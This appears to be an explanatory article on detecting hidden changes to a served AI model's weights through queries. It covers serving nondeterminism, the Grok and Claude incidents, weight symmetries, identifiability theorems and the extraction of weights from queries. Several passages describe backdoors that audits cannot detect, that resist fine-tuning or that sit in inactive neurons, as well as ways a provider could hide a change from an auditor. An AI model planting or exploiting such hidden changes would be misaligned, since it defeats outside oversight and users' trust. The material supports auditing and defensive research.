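# Detecting hidden changes to an AI model's weights from queries alone

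## What queries can show about a model's weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its computation depends on its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. These customers have query access, which means they can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the intermediate values inside the model.

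The provider that runs a model can change its weights at any time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list ordinary reasons for doing so, such as blocking a newly discovered way around the safety training, or saving money with a quantized version, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. They also list a malicious reason, which is that an insider or a compromised supplier could plant a backdoor, a change that someone who knows the right input can activate. Many customers rely on the model staying the same but have no practical way to check. A regulator who assesses a model once also assumes that the same model will keep answering afterwards. An auditor, meaning any outside party who tests the model, has to work out from queries alone whether there has been a hidden change, meaning a change to the weights that the auditor hasn't been told about.

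### From weights to answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input, the architecture and weights together produce a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula known as softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, then

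$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities at $\tau = 1$. The server draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. At temperature zero, the server instead takes the token with the highest score.

Queries give an auditor only partial information about a model's weights. One reason is that different weights can compute the same function. The simplest example in Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, is swapping two units in a hidden layer along with all their connections. This reorders the weights but leaves every output unchanged, so an auditor can't distinguish the two versions with any query. The auditor also sees the function's outputs only for the inputs they try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$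 different ten-token prompts, so even a very large audit leaves nearly all of them untried.

Whether an auditor can detect a change to the weights, and with how many queries, depends on what the interface returns. For example, a change to a toy model with three possible tokens might move the logits for some prompt from (2, 1, 0) to (2.1, 1, 0), which raises the probability of the first token from 66.5% to 68.7%. An interface that returns only a label, the model's top choice, gives the same answer before and after. Sampled text reflects the change, but the auditor has to repeat the prompt about 1,900 times before the standard error of the measured frequency falls to half the difference between the two probabilities. Log-probabilities show the change in a single query, as −0.408 against −0.375. But they don't fully determine the logits. If the change had instead added 1 to every logit, giving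 (3, 2, 1), every probability would have stayed the same, and only an interface that returns the full logits would have revealed the change.

Most commercial interfaces are at the less informative end of this range. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of those they could reach, 23% returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

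### Why the same weights give different answers

On most services, the same prompt sent twice at temperature zero can get different answers even when nobody has changed the model, so comparing the two answers is not a reliable test for changed weights.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model's calculation contains many long sums. Rounding makes results differ only when the order of additions varies, and for one server with one fixed set of requests it generally doesn't. But servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the sums differently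 for batches of different sizes. A customer's answer therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is.

Slight differences in arithmetic can grow into different texts. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

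Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero, with the same weights throughout, in twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU (the processors that run most models), two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. In 32-bit arithmetic the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only thirty problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. At one point where the answers from two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" was more likely by 0.01 percentage points.

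Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write down everything that a served answer depends on:

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the random seed for sampling, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the deployment (serving software, GPUs and so on), $T$ the tuning choices that the provider fixes in advance, and $B$ the state of the batch. The auditor chooses most of $x$ and sometimes $s$, and reads $y$. Varying only $B$, by changing the load on a server running the popular software SGLang, changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

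Providers can remove the influence of $B$, but this slows the model's responses. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, both have deterministic modes, but *LLM-42* (January 2026) described such serving as largely confined to debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues measured the delay per token in these modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times normal. Their own system, from November 2026, reduces it to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. If a provider served a model deterministically and kept the seed and the deployment fixed, a single differing answer to the same full prompt would prove that something had changed. Otherwise, the auditor needs statistics. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the returned log-probabilities fluctuated around a stable average, so an auditor can compare averages but not individual readings.

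### Altered outputs without altered weights

An auditor could mistake other things besides random noise for a change of weights. Two well-documented cases from 2025 involved large, lasting changes in what users saw.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt, the text that a provider places before the user's message. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on. In July, Grok praised Hitler. This time, xAI said that an update to other code had restored discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for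 the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). Chauvin and colleagues count three such incidents at Grok that year, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In the other case, Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) dates one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and a second, which also affected a smaller model, from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises a later, fuller postmortem, which describes three overlapping faults. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers corrupted token generation, and a compiler bug disrupted the step that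 picks the highest-scoring tokens.

Anthropic did not detect these faults for weeks, even though it could inspect everything, including the weights. Its evaluations missed them "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage of the postmortem quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Complaints from users helped the company find the bugs.

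According to the companies, neither case involved a change to the weights. In the notation of Xin and colleagues, the Grok incidents altered $x$ and the Claude faults altered $D$. An auditor who noticed the new behaviour and inferred that someone had retrained the model would have been wrong about the cause. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could also have produced a chatbot that keeps returning to one political subject, and the outputs alone probably could not have shown whether the weights had changed. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on the companies' explanations.

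In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt asking for shorter answers. The API was unaffected, so an auditor querying it during those weeks would have correctly found nothing wrong with the model, but would have missed the problems in the product.

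### Three questions, with and without a reference

Three questions about a hidden change are often confused. The easiest is whether anything has changed, and a difference between two distributions of outputs is enough to answer yes. Identifying what behaviour has changed is harder, because it requires finding the inputs on which the model now acts differently and describing how. Identifying which weights have changed is hardest, because it requires inferring the weights from the function the model computes.

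A shift in the log-probabilities after the prompt "x" can reveal that someone has fine-tuned a model, but not what the fine-tuning was for. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) frames the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, $\theta_0 = \theta_1$ and $\theta_0 \neq \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ is the model's weights at an initial stage and $\theta_1$ is its weights at a later one. But its method compares outputs, and it aims to detect changes of any origin, including system prompts and routing errors. A positive result therefore supports the conclusion that the weights have changed only if the auditor can rule out the other causes. A negative result means that the test found no difference on the prompts it used, which doesn't show that the weights are equal.

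All of this supposes that the auditor has a reference to compare the present model with. The reference may be a record of earlier outputs, which is useful only for the prompts in the record. If the developer has published the weights, it may instead be a trusted copy of the model, which the auditor can run on new prompts at any time. However, a copy on the auditor's own machines has its own $D$ and $B$, so small discrepancies will appear even if the provider is serving the same weights. With either kind of reference, a backdoor that was already in the model when the record or copy was made will look like normal behaviour.

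An auditor who has access only to the current model has a much harder task. With nothing to compare it with, the auditor cannot test directly whether the model has changed, and has to ask whether it does anything an honest developer would not have wanted. That requires some idea of what to look for, and luck or skill in finding the inputs that trigger the behavior.

Both kinds of auditor face four obstacles. Some changes to the weights leave the model's function the same, so no query can reveal them. Others alter the outputs only in response to a trigger, an input or feature of inputs so rare that an auditor may never test it. Cryptography makes it possible to plant a change that alters the function but that no efficient test can find. Finally, the provider controls which model answers each query, so the auditor may be testing a different model from the one everyone else uses.

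## Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

The smallest network that allows an invisible change of weights has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Suppose the neuron uses ReLU (the rectified linear unit), an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A provider serves the network $f$ and then swaps in the network $g$:

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad g(x) = 0.75\cdot\max(0,\,8x-4).$$

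All three weights have changed, including the neuron's bias, which is the constant term. But $8x-4$ is four times $2x-1$, and the output weight is four times smaller, so the changes cancel. Both networks output 0 up to $x=0.5$ and $6x-3$ above it, so an auditor can't tell them apart with any query.

To put this in general terms, fix an architecture and let $f_\theta$ be the function that it computes with weights $\theta$. Two sets of weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are functionally equivalent if $f_{\theta_0}(x)=f_{\theta_1}(x)$ for every input $x$. Weights $\theta$ are identifiable if

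$$f_\eta = f_\theta \;\Longrightarrow\; \eta\sim\theta \qquad\text{for every set of weights } \eta,$$

where $\eta\sim\theta$ means that a short list of standard changes, such as the rescaling above, turns one into the other. If a model's weights are identifiable, every hidden change either alters the output for some input or is on the list. Otherwise there are further invisible changes, which may be hard to describe.

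### Symmetries of common components

A change that preserves the function whatever values the weights have is a symmetry of the architecture. The main ones, most of which Zhao and colleagues list in their survey, are these:

| Component | Change that leaves the function the same |
|---|---|
| Layer of neurons with the same activation function | Reorder the neurons, along with all their connections |
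| ReLU neuron | Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by any positive number, and divide the outgoing weights by it |
| Neuron with the S-shaped activation function tanh | Reverse the signs of the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights |
| Weights just before batch normalization, a step that gives each neuron's values a standard spread | Multiply each neuron's weights by any positive number |
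| Attention head | Multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix and undo this in the key matrix; do the same with the value and output matrices |
| Final layer before the softmax | Add the same vector to the weights for every token |

Attention heads, the parts of a language model that let the calculation for one token draw on other tokens, allow the most freedom. A head compares tokens $m$ and $n$, which the model represents by row vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$, through the score

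$$x_m W_Q W_K^{\top} x_n^{\top},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. For any invertible matrix $A$, a provider can replace $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(A^{-1})^{\top}$. In the score, $A$ and $A^{-1}$ then stand side by side and cancel. If queries and keys have 128 entries, a common size, $A$ contains 16,384 numbers that the provider can choose almost freely.

Whether a change is visible can also depend on what the interface returns. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every token shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount, as in the earlier three-token example. This is visible only if the interface returns full logits. If it returns only the most likely token, multiplying the whole final layer by any positive number is also invisible.

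Neurons that never switch on also allow weight changes that don't affect the function. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a neuron computing $\max(0, ax+b)$ outputs zero for every $x$ if $a=b=0$, and also if $a=0$ and $b=-1$, but no rescaling turns one pair into the other. In a deeper network, if $h$ is the output of another ReLU neuron, it is never negative, so a neuron that computes $\max(0, -1-h)$ never switches on. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output.

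All this assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, reordering the neurons of one layer also reorders the additions in the next, so rounding can alter the last digits of the output. An auditor of a fully deterministic service might notice this, but would have trouble distinguishing it from a change in the serving software. Multiplying by four, as in the one-neuron example, changes only the exponent of a binary number, so the two networks in that example normally give identical outputs.

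### Complete lists for tanh networks

Knowing some symmetries doesn't rule out others. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the list was complete for tanh networks with one hidden layer. With one input and $h$ hidden neurons, such a network computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

Sussmann's theorem requires that the network has no redundant neurons. A neuron is redundant if its outgoing weight $a_i$ is zero, if its incoming weight $b_i$ is zero (so that it only adds a constant), or if another neuron has the same $b$ and $c$ or their negatives. Without redundant neurons, the only equivalent weights come from reordering neurons and flipping signs. That still gives $2^h \cdot h!$ versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten neurons, but no continuous path of equivalent weights connects them.

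Farrugia-Roberts (2023) proved in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that if a network has redundant neurons, all the weight settings that compute the same function form one connected set. If half the neurons would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two of these settings. A provider could move the weights a long way along such a path without changing the output.

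Charles Fefferman extended the theorem to networks with several hidden layers in 1994. He treated the network as a function of complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points, and recovered the architecture and weights from the pattern of these points. The proof needs strong conditions, which *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) states in full. Every neuron must connect to every neuron in the next layer, and the biases within a layer must be nonzero and all different. The ratio of any two weights leaving the same neuron must not be a fraction with a denominator of $100D^2$ or less, where $D$ is the number of neurons in the next layer.

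Almost all real numbers satisfy the last condition, but the numbers stored in a computer generally don't, so a theorem about "almost all" weights can fail to cover the weights of a real model. A weight in the 16-bit format BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so the ratio of two such weights is a fraction whose denominator is at most 255 times a power of two. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the condition excludes ratios with denominators up to 100 million, so any two weights of broadly similar size would violate it.

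Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these conditions. They proved that a tanh network's function determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, for any depth and any pattern of connections. The result requires that every neuron contribute to the output, and that no two neurons receive the same inputs with weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

### ReLU networks

The same approach fails for ReLU. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that several layers of ReLU neurons can combine to give zero for every input even when no single layer contains a simple redundancy, so networks can be equivalent in ways that reordering and rescaling don't explain. One hidden layer is enough for a simple case of such a hidden symmetry:

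$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1) \;=\; 1+\max(0,-x)-\max(0,1-x).$$

Both sides are 0 for negative $x$, rise to 1 at $x=1$ and stay there. But the neurons on the left switch on as $x$ increases, while those on the right switch off, so rescaling by a positive number can't turn the left side into the right.

Results for deeper ReLU networks rely on the geometry of the function, which consists of flat pieces with a fold wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the one-neuron example, the slope changes by 6 at the fold, $x=0.5$. With one hidden layer, the change in slope at a neuron's fold is its outgoing weight times the length of its vector of incoming weights, here $3\times 2$ or $0.75\times 8$. Queries can locate the fold and measure the product, but they can't determine the two factors separately.

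When there are two or more inputs, a first-layer neuron has a straight fold, while a later neuron's fold bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer. Someone who knew the function everywhere could use these bends to work out which neurons come first, and then reconstruct the network layer by layer.

Two papers from 2020 built on this idea. Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Rolnick and Kording's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* gave a reconstruction method related to the algorithms that recover weights from queries. But Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that neither paper proves identifiability in the full sense.

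Phuong and Lampert's theorem establishes uniqueness only among generic weights, meaning weights without exact coincidences such as three folds meeting at one point in a plane. Rolnick and Kording's theorem applies only to weights that meet its own geometric assumptions, chiefly that the folds of neurons in neighbouring layers cross and that every fold is visible in the final function. In both cases, weights outside the class might compute the same function as weights inside it. Ordinary training may seldom produce such weights, but a provider who wants to hide a change can choose them.

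Grillo and Montúfar close this gap for at least some weights. Their theorem covers every fully connected ReLU architecture in which the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, and it shows that the architecture has an open set of weights that are identifiable among all weights. The proof has three steps:

1. They build a network one layer at a time, so that the folds of neighbouring layers cross where the final output still shows them.
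2. They show that the pattern of crossings depends only on the function. Any generic weights that compute the same function must therefore have the same pattern, and reconstruction gives the same network.
3. They deal with the non-generic weights by counting dimensions. These weights produce too thin a set of functions to match a whole open region, so there is a smaller open region whose functions they can't produce at all.

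Whether weights can be identified is still an open question for networks that have a layer with a single neuron. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so the folds made by later layers can't cross each other. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable weights.

### How many directions are invisible

Part of the 2026 result is a count of how many independent ways there are to change the function by adjusting the weights slightly. This count is called the functional dimension. To find it, let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be all the numbers that the network outputs for some finite list of inputs, and form the matrix

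$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The matrix records how much each output changes when each weight changes, and its rank is the number of independent effects. The functional dimension is the highest rank over all choices of weights and lists of inputs. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for the architectures their theorem covers, the functional dimension equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron reduces the dimension by one because its scaling factor can vary without changing the function. The network in the one-neuron example is too narrow for the theorem, but the same formula holds. It has three weights and one hidden neuron, and the possible small changes to its function are described by two numbers, the position of the fold and the change of slope.

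In larger networks, only a tiny fraction of the directions are invisible. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs has 89,610 weights, counting biases. Its functional dimension is at most 89,410, though the rank can be lower at particular weights, for instance if some neurons are inactive. Where the matrix reaches its full rank, a small random change has essentially no chance of being exactly invisible. Fine-tuning and quantization will therefore almost always alter the network's function, even if only slightly, and an exactly invisible change usually has to be deliberate.

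It would be natural to expect that a network with no unnecessary neurons is identifiable, as it is for tanh. Grillo and Montúfar show that for ReLU this is false. Their counterexample contains two neurons that are always on. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, so neither is ever negative, and the next layer contains

$$p=\max(0,\,u+2v+1), \qquad q=\max(0,\,2u+v+1).$$

Both neurons stay on for every input, so they just compute sums. If their outputs $p$ and $q$ contribute $3p+q$ to one output of the next layer and $p+2q$ to another, the provider can replace $p$ with $p' = p+0.1q$, which is also always positive, and use $3p'+0.7q$ and $p'+1.9q$ instead. Both sums remain the same. Any invertible mixing that keeps both neurons always on also works. Scaling already accounts for two of the four numbers in the mixing matrix, which leaves two new invisible directions.

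In the full construction, no network of the same depth with fewer neurons can compute the function, so the extra freedom to change the weights doesn't come from surplus neurons. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer. Most practical networks are larger.

### What an open set leaves out

A set of weights is open if, for every member, it also contains all weights close enough to that member. An open set can be very small. The numbers strictly between 0.5 and 0.5001 form an open set, and a random number between 0 and 1 lands there once in 10,000 tries on average. In the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper, "networks" means architectures, and an architecture "admits" identifiable parameters if it has some. The theorem doesn't show that most weights are identifiable, or that a particular trained network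 is.

The counterexample with always-on neurons also yields an open set of non-identifiable weights. The same architecture can therefore have one region of identifiable weights and another of non-identifiable ones, and the paper lists the size of the identifiable region as an open question. But in networks with polynomial activation functions, if one generic set of weights is identifiable, all generic sets are.

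According to Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby and colleagues (2023) estimated experimentally how often ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries, and found that the probability rises with the width of the input and the layers but falls with depth. However, trained weights aren't a random sample, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour redundant networks because they compute simpler functions. An auditor would therefore need to check identifiability for the actual weights, which requires seeing them.

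### Attention and deep language models

The table lists almost all the symmetries of a single attention layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete list for attention without position information: a provider can reorder the heads and, in each head, apply one invertible matrix to the query-key pair and another to the value-output pair. The theorem requires that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same product $W_QW_K^\top$, conditions that almost all weights satisfy.

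Their new result concerns rotary position encoding, which many current language models use to represent word order. It inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices, and the rotation depends on the distance between the tokens:

$$x_m W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^{\top} x_n^{\top}.$$

The rotations now separate $A$ from $A^{-1}$, so the two cancel only if $A$ commutes with every rotation. This limits $A$ to rotating and scaling separate pairs of coordinates. For a head of size 128, the query-key pair drops from 16,384 free parameters to 128, while the value-output pair keeps all 16,384 because the rotations don't affect it. In a model that represents tokens by vectors of 4,096 numbers, such a head has about 2.1 million weights, so the number of invisible directions falls from 1.6% of the number of weights to 0.8%.

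A language model stacks many such layers, with other components between them, and new symmetries can involve several layers at once. Tran and colleagues cite an example from Theus and colleagues (2025): in models that use RMSNorm normalization, a provider can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and adjust all the neighbouring weights to compensate. Tran and colleagues knew of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and the ReLU theorems concern only fully connected networks without attention. So even if an auditor knew the complete function of a deployed language model, no theorem yet describes everything that could still differ in its weights.

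### Nearly equal functions and finite records

An auditor never has the complete function, and real measurements contain noise. A more practical question is whether two models with nearly equal outputs must have nearly equal weights, apart from the known symmetries. Mathematicians call this property inverse stability, and it can fail badly even when the weights are identifiable. Consider

$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-0.001) \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5\cdot\max(0,x)+0.5\cdot\max(0,x-0.001).$$

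Two weights change by 0.5 each, but the outputs never change by more than 0.0005. The two neurons have almost the same fold, so increasing one weight nearly makes up for decreasing the other. Moving the folds closer together can make the output change arbitrarily small while the weight change stays the same. If a service's outputs fluctuate by more than this, the auditor would have to average many answers to see the change.

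The two functions are easier to tell apart by their slopes than by their values, since between 0 and 0.001 one has slope 1 and the other 1.5. In *How Degenerate Is the Parametrization of Neural Networks with the ReLU Activation Function?*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) showed that inverse stability fails for ReLU networks in general. For networks with one hidden layer, they restored it by restricting the weights and using a distance measure that includes slopes. An auditor of a language model can't easily do the same, because prompts consist of separate tokens and can't be changed by a thousandth.

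A weaker guarantee holds if the weights stay within fixed limits and the reference weights are identifiable. As the difference between the functions shrinks to zero, the weights must approach the reference weights or one of their listed equivalents. Otherwise, they could converge to weights that compute the same function but aren't on the list. But this doesn't bound how far apart the weights can be at any given difference, so it doesn't help an auditor decide whether agreement to three decimal places is close enough.

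Many more weight changes preserve a finite record of answers than preserve the whole function. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 prompts to a model with 8 billion weights and receives 20 log-probabilities for each. The record contains 200,000 numbers, so there are at least 7.9998 billion independent directions in which a very small weight change has no effect on the record, to a first approximation. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetries" for transformations that exactly preserve the outputs, but only on chosen inputs. Almost all of these changes would alter the answer to some other prompt, so a different query could in principle reveal them. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open problem.

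### Whether an invisible change is harmless

A weight change that leaves the model's function exactly the same makes no difference to users as long as nobody modifies the model further. But companies often fine-tune and quantize models, and both procedures act on the weights, so two models that computed the same function before can compute different functions afterward.

The one-neuron networks $f$ and $g$ show how. Suppose a customer wants the output at $x=1$ to be 4 instead of 3, and takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, the networks become

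$$3.01\cdot\max(0,\,2.03x-0.97) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.79\cdot\max(0,\,8.0075x-3.9925).$$

Both models used to give 9 at $x=2$, but they now give 9.30 and 9.50. Training two equivalent models on the same data with the same procedure has made them compute different functions.

Quantization can also make $f$ and $g$ give different outputs. If a provider rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, $f$ doesn't change, because its weights, 3, 2 and −1, are already whole numbers. In $g$, the output weight of 0.75 becomes 1, and the output at $x=1$ rises from 3 to 4. Real quantization is much finer and usually stores a scale factor with each block of weights, which compensates for some rescalings. But all the weights in a block share one factor, so making one of them much larger leaves less precision for the others.

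Inactive neurons carry a different risk. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, h-10)$, and $h$, which comes from earlier layers, never exceeds 9. The neuron always outputs 0, so no query gives any information about its outgoing weights. Gradient descent doesn't change the neuron's own weights, but it does change the earlier layers. If fine-tuning pushes $h$ above 10 for some inputs, the outgoing weights begin to influence the answers, and someone might have chosen them for that purpose. A query-only audit before the fine-tuning could not have detected this.

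A model can also be made to resist later training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that any neural network can be converted into one that computes exactly the same function and that gradient descent does not alter, whatever the loss function. The new network is larger by a constant factor and has one more layer. A customer who found a planted backdoor or an ordinary fault in such a model could not remove it by gradient descent. The theorem doesn't cover other methods, such as adding random noise to the weights or training a new model from scratch.

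Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing its weights. These customers would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, so the resistance would itself be a clue. Unlike an auditor who can only send queries, one with this access could fine-tune the served model and a trusted copy on the same data and compare the results, as with the values 9.30 and 9.50 above. The comparison is fair only if the provider discloses the training procedure and follows it faithfully, because a different step size or random seed would also make the results differ.

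## Recovering weights from queries

An auditor who could recover a model's weights from its answers could find a hidden change by recovering the weights twice, some time apart, and comparing the results. Rescaling and reordering neurons don't affect the function, so the auditor would first have to put both results into a standard form. For a ReLU network, one such form rescales each neuron so that its vector of incoming weights has length one, and multiplies its outgoing weights by the original length. The one-neuron networks from the previous section, $f(x)=3\max(0,2x-1)$ and $g(x)=0.75\max(0,8x-4)$, both become $6\max(0,x-0.5)$. If a later recovery gave $6\max(0,x-0.55)$, the auditor would know how much the neuron's bias had changed relative to its incoming weight.

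Researchers call the recovery of a model's weights from queries "extraction". Most study it as a threat, because a competitor could use it to copy an expensive model without paying for the training. Current algorithms work on small networks and on isolated parts of larger ones, but not on a whole commercial language model.

### Reading a neuron from its fold

Five queries are enough for the one-neuron network if the auditor knows its architecture. Queries at 0 and 0.01 give a slope of 0 on the left, and queries at 0.99 and 1 give a slope of 6 on the right. The two lines, $y=0$ and $y=6x-3$, cross at $x=0.5$, and a fifth query there returns 0, which confirms the fold. The fold's position determines the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, which is −0.5. The jump in slope determines the product of the outgoing weight and the absolute value of the incoming weight, which is 6, but not either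 weight separately.

The fold alone also doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. The neuron in $3\max(0,1-2x)$ is active below 0.5 instead of above it, but the slope again rises by 6 at 0.5, from −6 to 0. The flat stretch on the left in the one-neuron network shows that its neuron is active on the right, but in a larger network other neurons add their own slopes on both sides, so neither side looks flat.

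Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built a practical method for networks with up to three hidden layers on these ideas. They treated the network like a cipher whose key an attacker works out by choosing messages to encrypt. Their attacker knows the architecture, can send any list of real numbers as input, and receives the raw output, which the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic. The method recovers one layer at a time:

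1. Find folds. The attacker measures the slope at both ends of a line through the input space. If the slopes differ, there is at least one fold between them, and a binary search narrows down its position.
2. Read the weight direction. At a point $x$ on a neuron's fold, the attacker takes a small step $\epsilon\Delta$ forwards and backwards. The contributions of all the other neurons cancel, which leaves

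$$f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)=\epsilon\,c\,|w\cdot\Delta|,$$

   where $w$ is the neuron's vector of incoming weights and $c$ is the same for every direction $\Delta$. Suppose that steps along the first and second inputs give results in the ratio 2 to 1. The two weights then have sizes in that ratio. A step along both inputs at once gives 3 on the same scale if the weights have the same sign, and 1 if they have opposite signs. Repeating this for every input yields $w$ up to a factor, which may be negative.
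3. Settle the sign of that factor, which shows on which side of the fold the neuron is on.
4. Remove the layer. The attacker can now calculate the layer's output for any input, and treats these outputs as the inputs to the next layer.

From the second layer on, the attacker can't fully control a layer's inputs, because some neurons in the previous layer are off. The weights on those neurons' outputs have no effect at that point, so they don't appear in the measurement. One point on a neuron's fold might give $(a,b,0,d,0)$, and another might give a multiple of $(a,b,0,0,e)$. If the first two entries have the same ratio in both measurements, the attacker assumes that both came from the same neuron and merges them into $(a,b,0,d,e)$. The third weight is still missing, so the attacker follows the fold to other regions of the input space, where the third neuron of the previous layer may be on.

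### From three hidden layers to eight

Finding the signs was the slow step in the 2020 attack. In general, the attacker had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations. The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers and only 1,110 weights.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a point on the neuron's fold and nudges the input in a direction that changes this neuron's value a lot and the others' values little. The ReLU blocks the change on the side where the neuron is off and lets it through to the output on the other side. A single comparison of the two sides can mislead, so the attacker repeats it at about 200 points and takes the overall result. On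 a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, this and two related techniques found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But the experiment was given the correct weight directions at the start, so it removed one bottleneck but did not extract a network of that size from queries alone.

Reading the weight directions failed in deep networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt by Foerster and colleagues on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. After 36 hours on the fourth layer, the attempt had recovered 6 of that layer's 16 neurons.

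One cause of the failure is a lack of independent measurements. If only two neurons in an early layer are active at a point, everything after that layer depends on two numbers, so measurements at that point can't separate the effects of three weights. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the fold points gave a unique answer. Liu and colleagues combined the incomplete answers from pairs of points on the same fold, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

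The other cause is confusion between layers. A neuron from a deeper layer can produce consistent measurements that seem to come from the target layer. Liu and colleagues filter these out using the fact that a neuron's fold bends only where it crosses the fold of a neuron in an earlier layer. If the fold bends where the layers recovered so far predict no bend, the neuron must be deeper than the target layer. This test misses some deeper neurons, so they also discard groups of measurements that are unusually small or that match many known deeper points.

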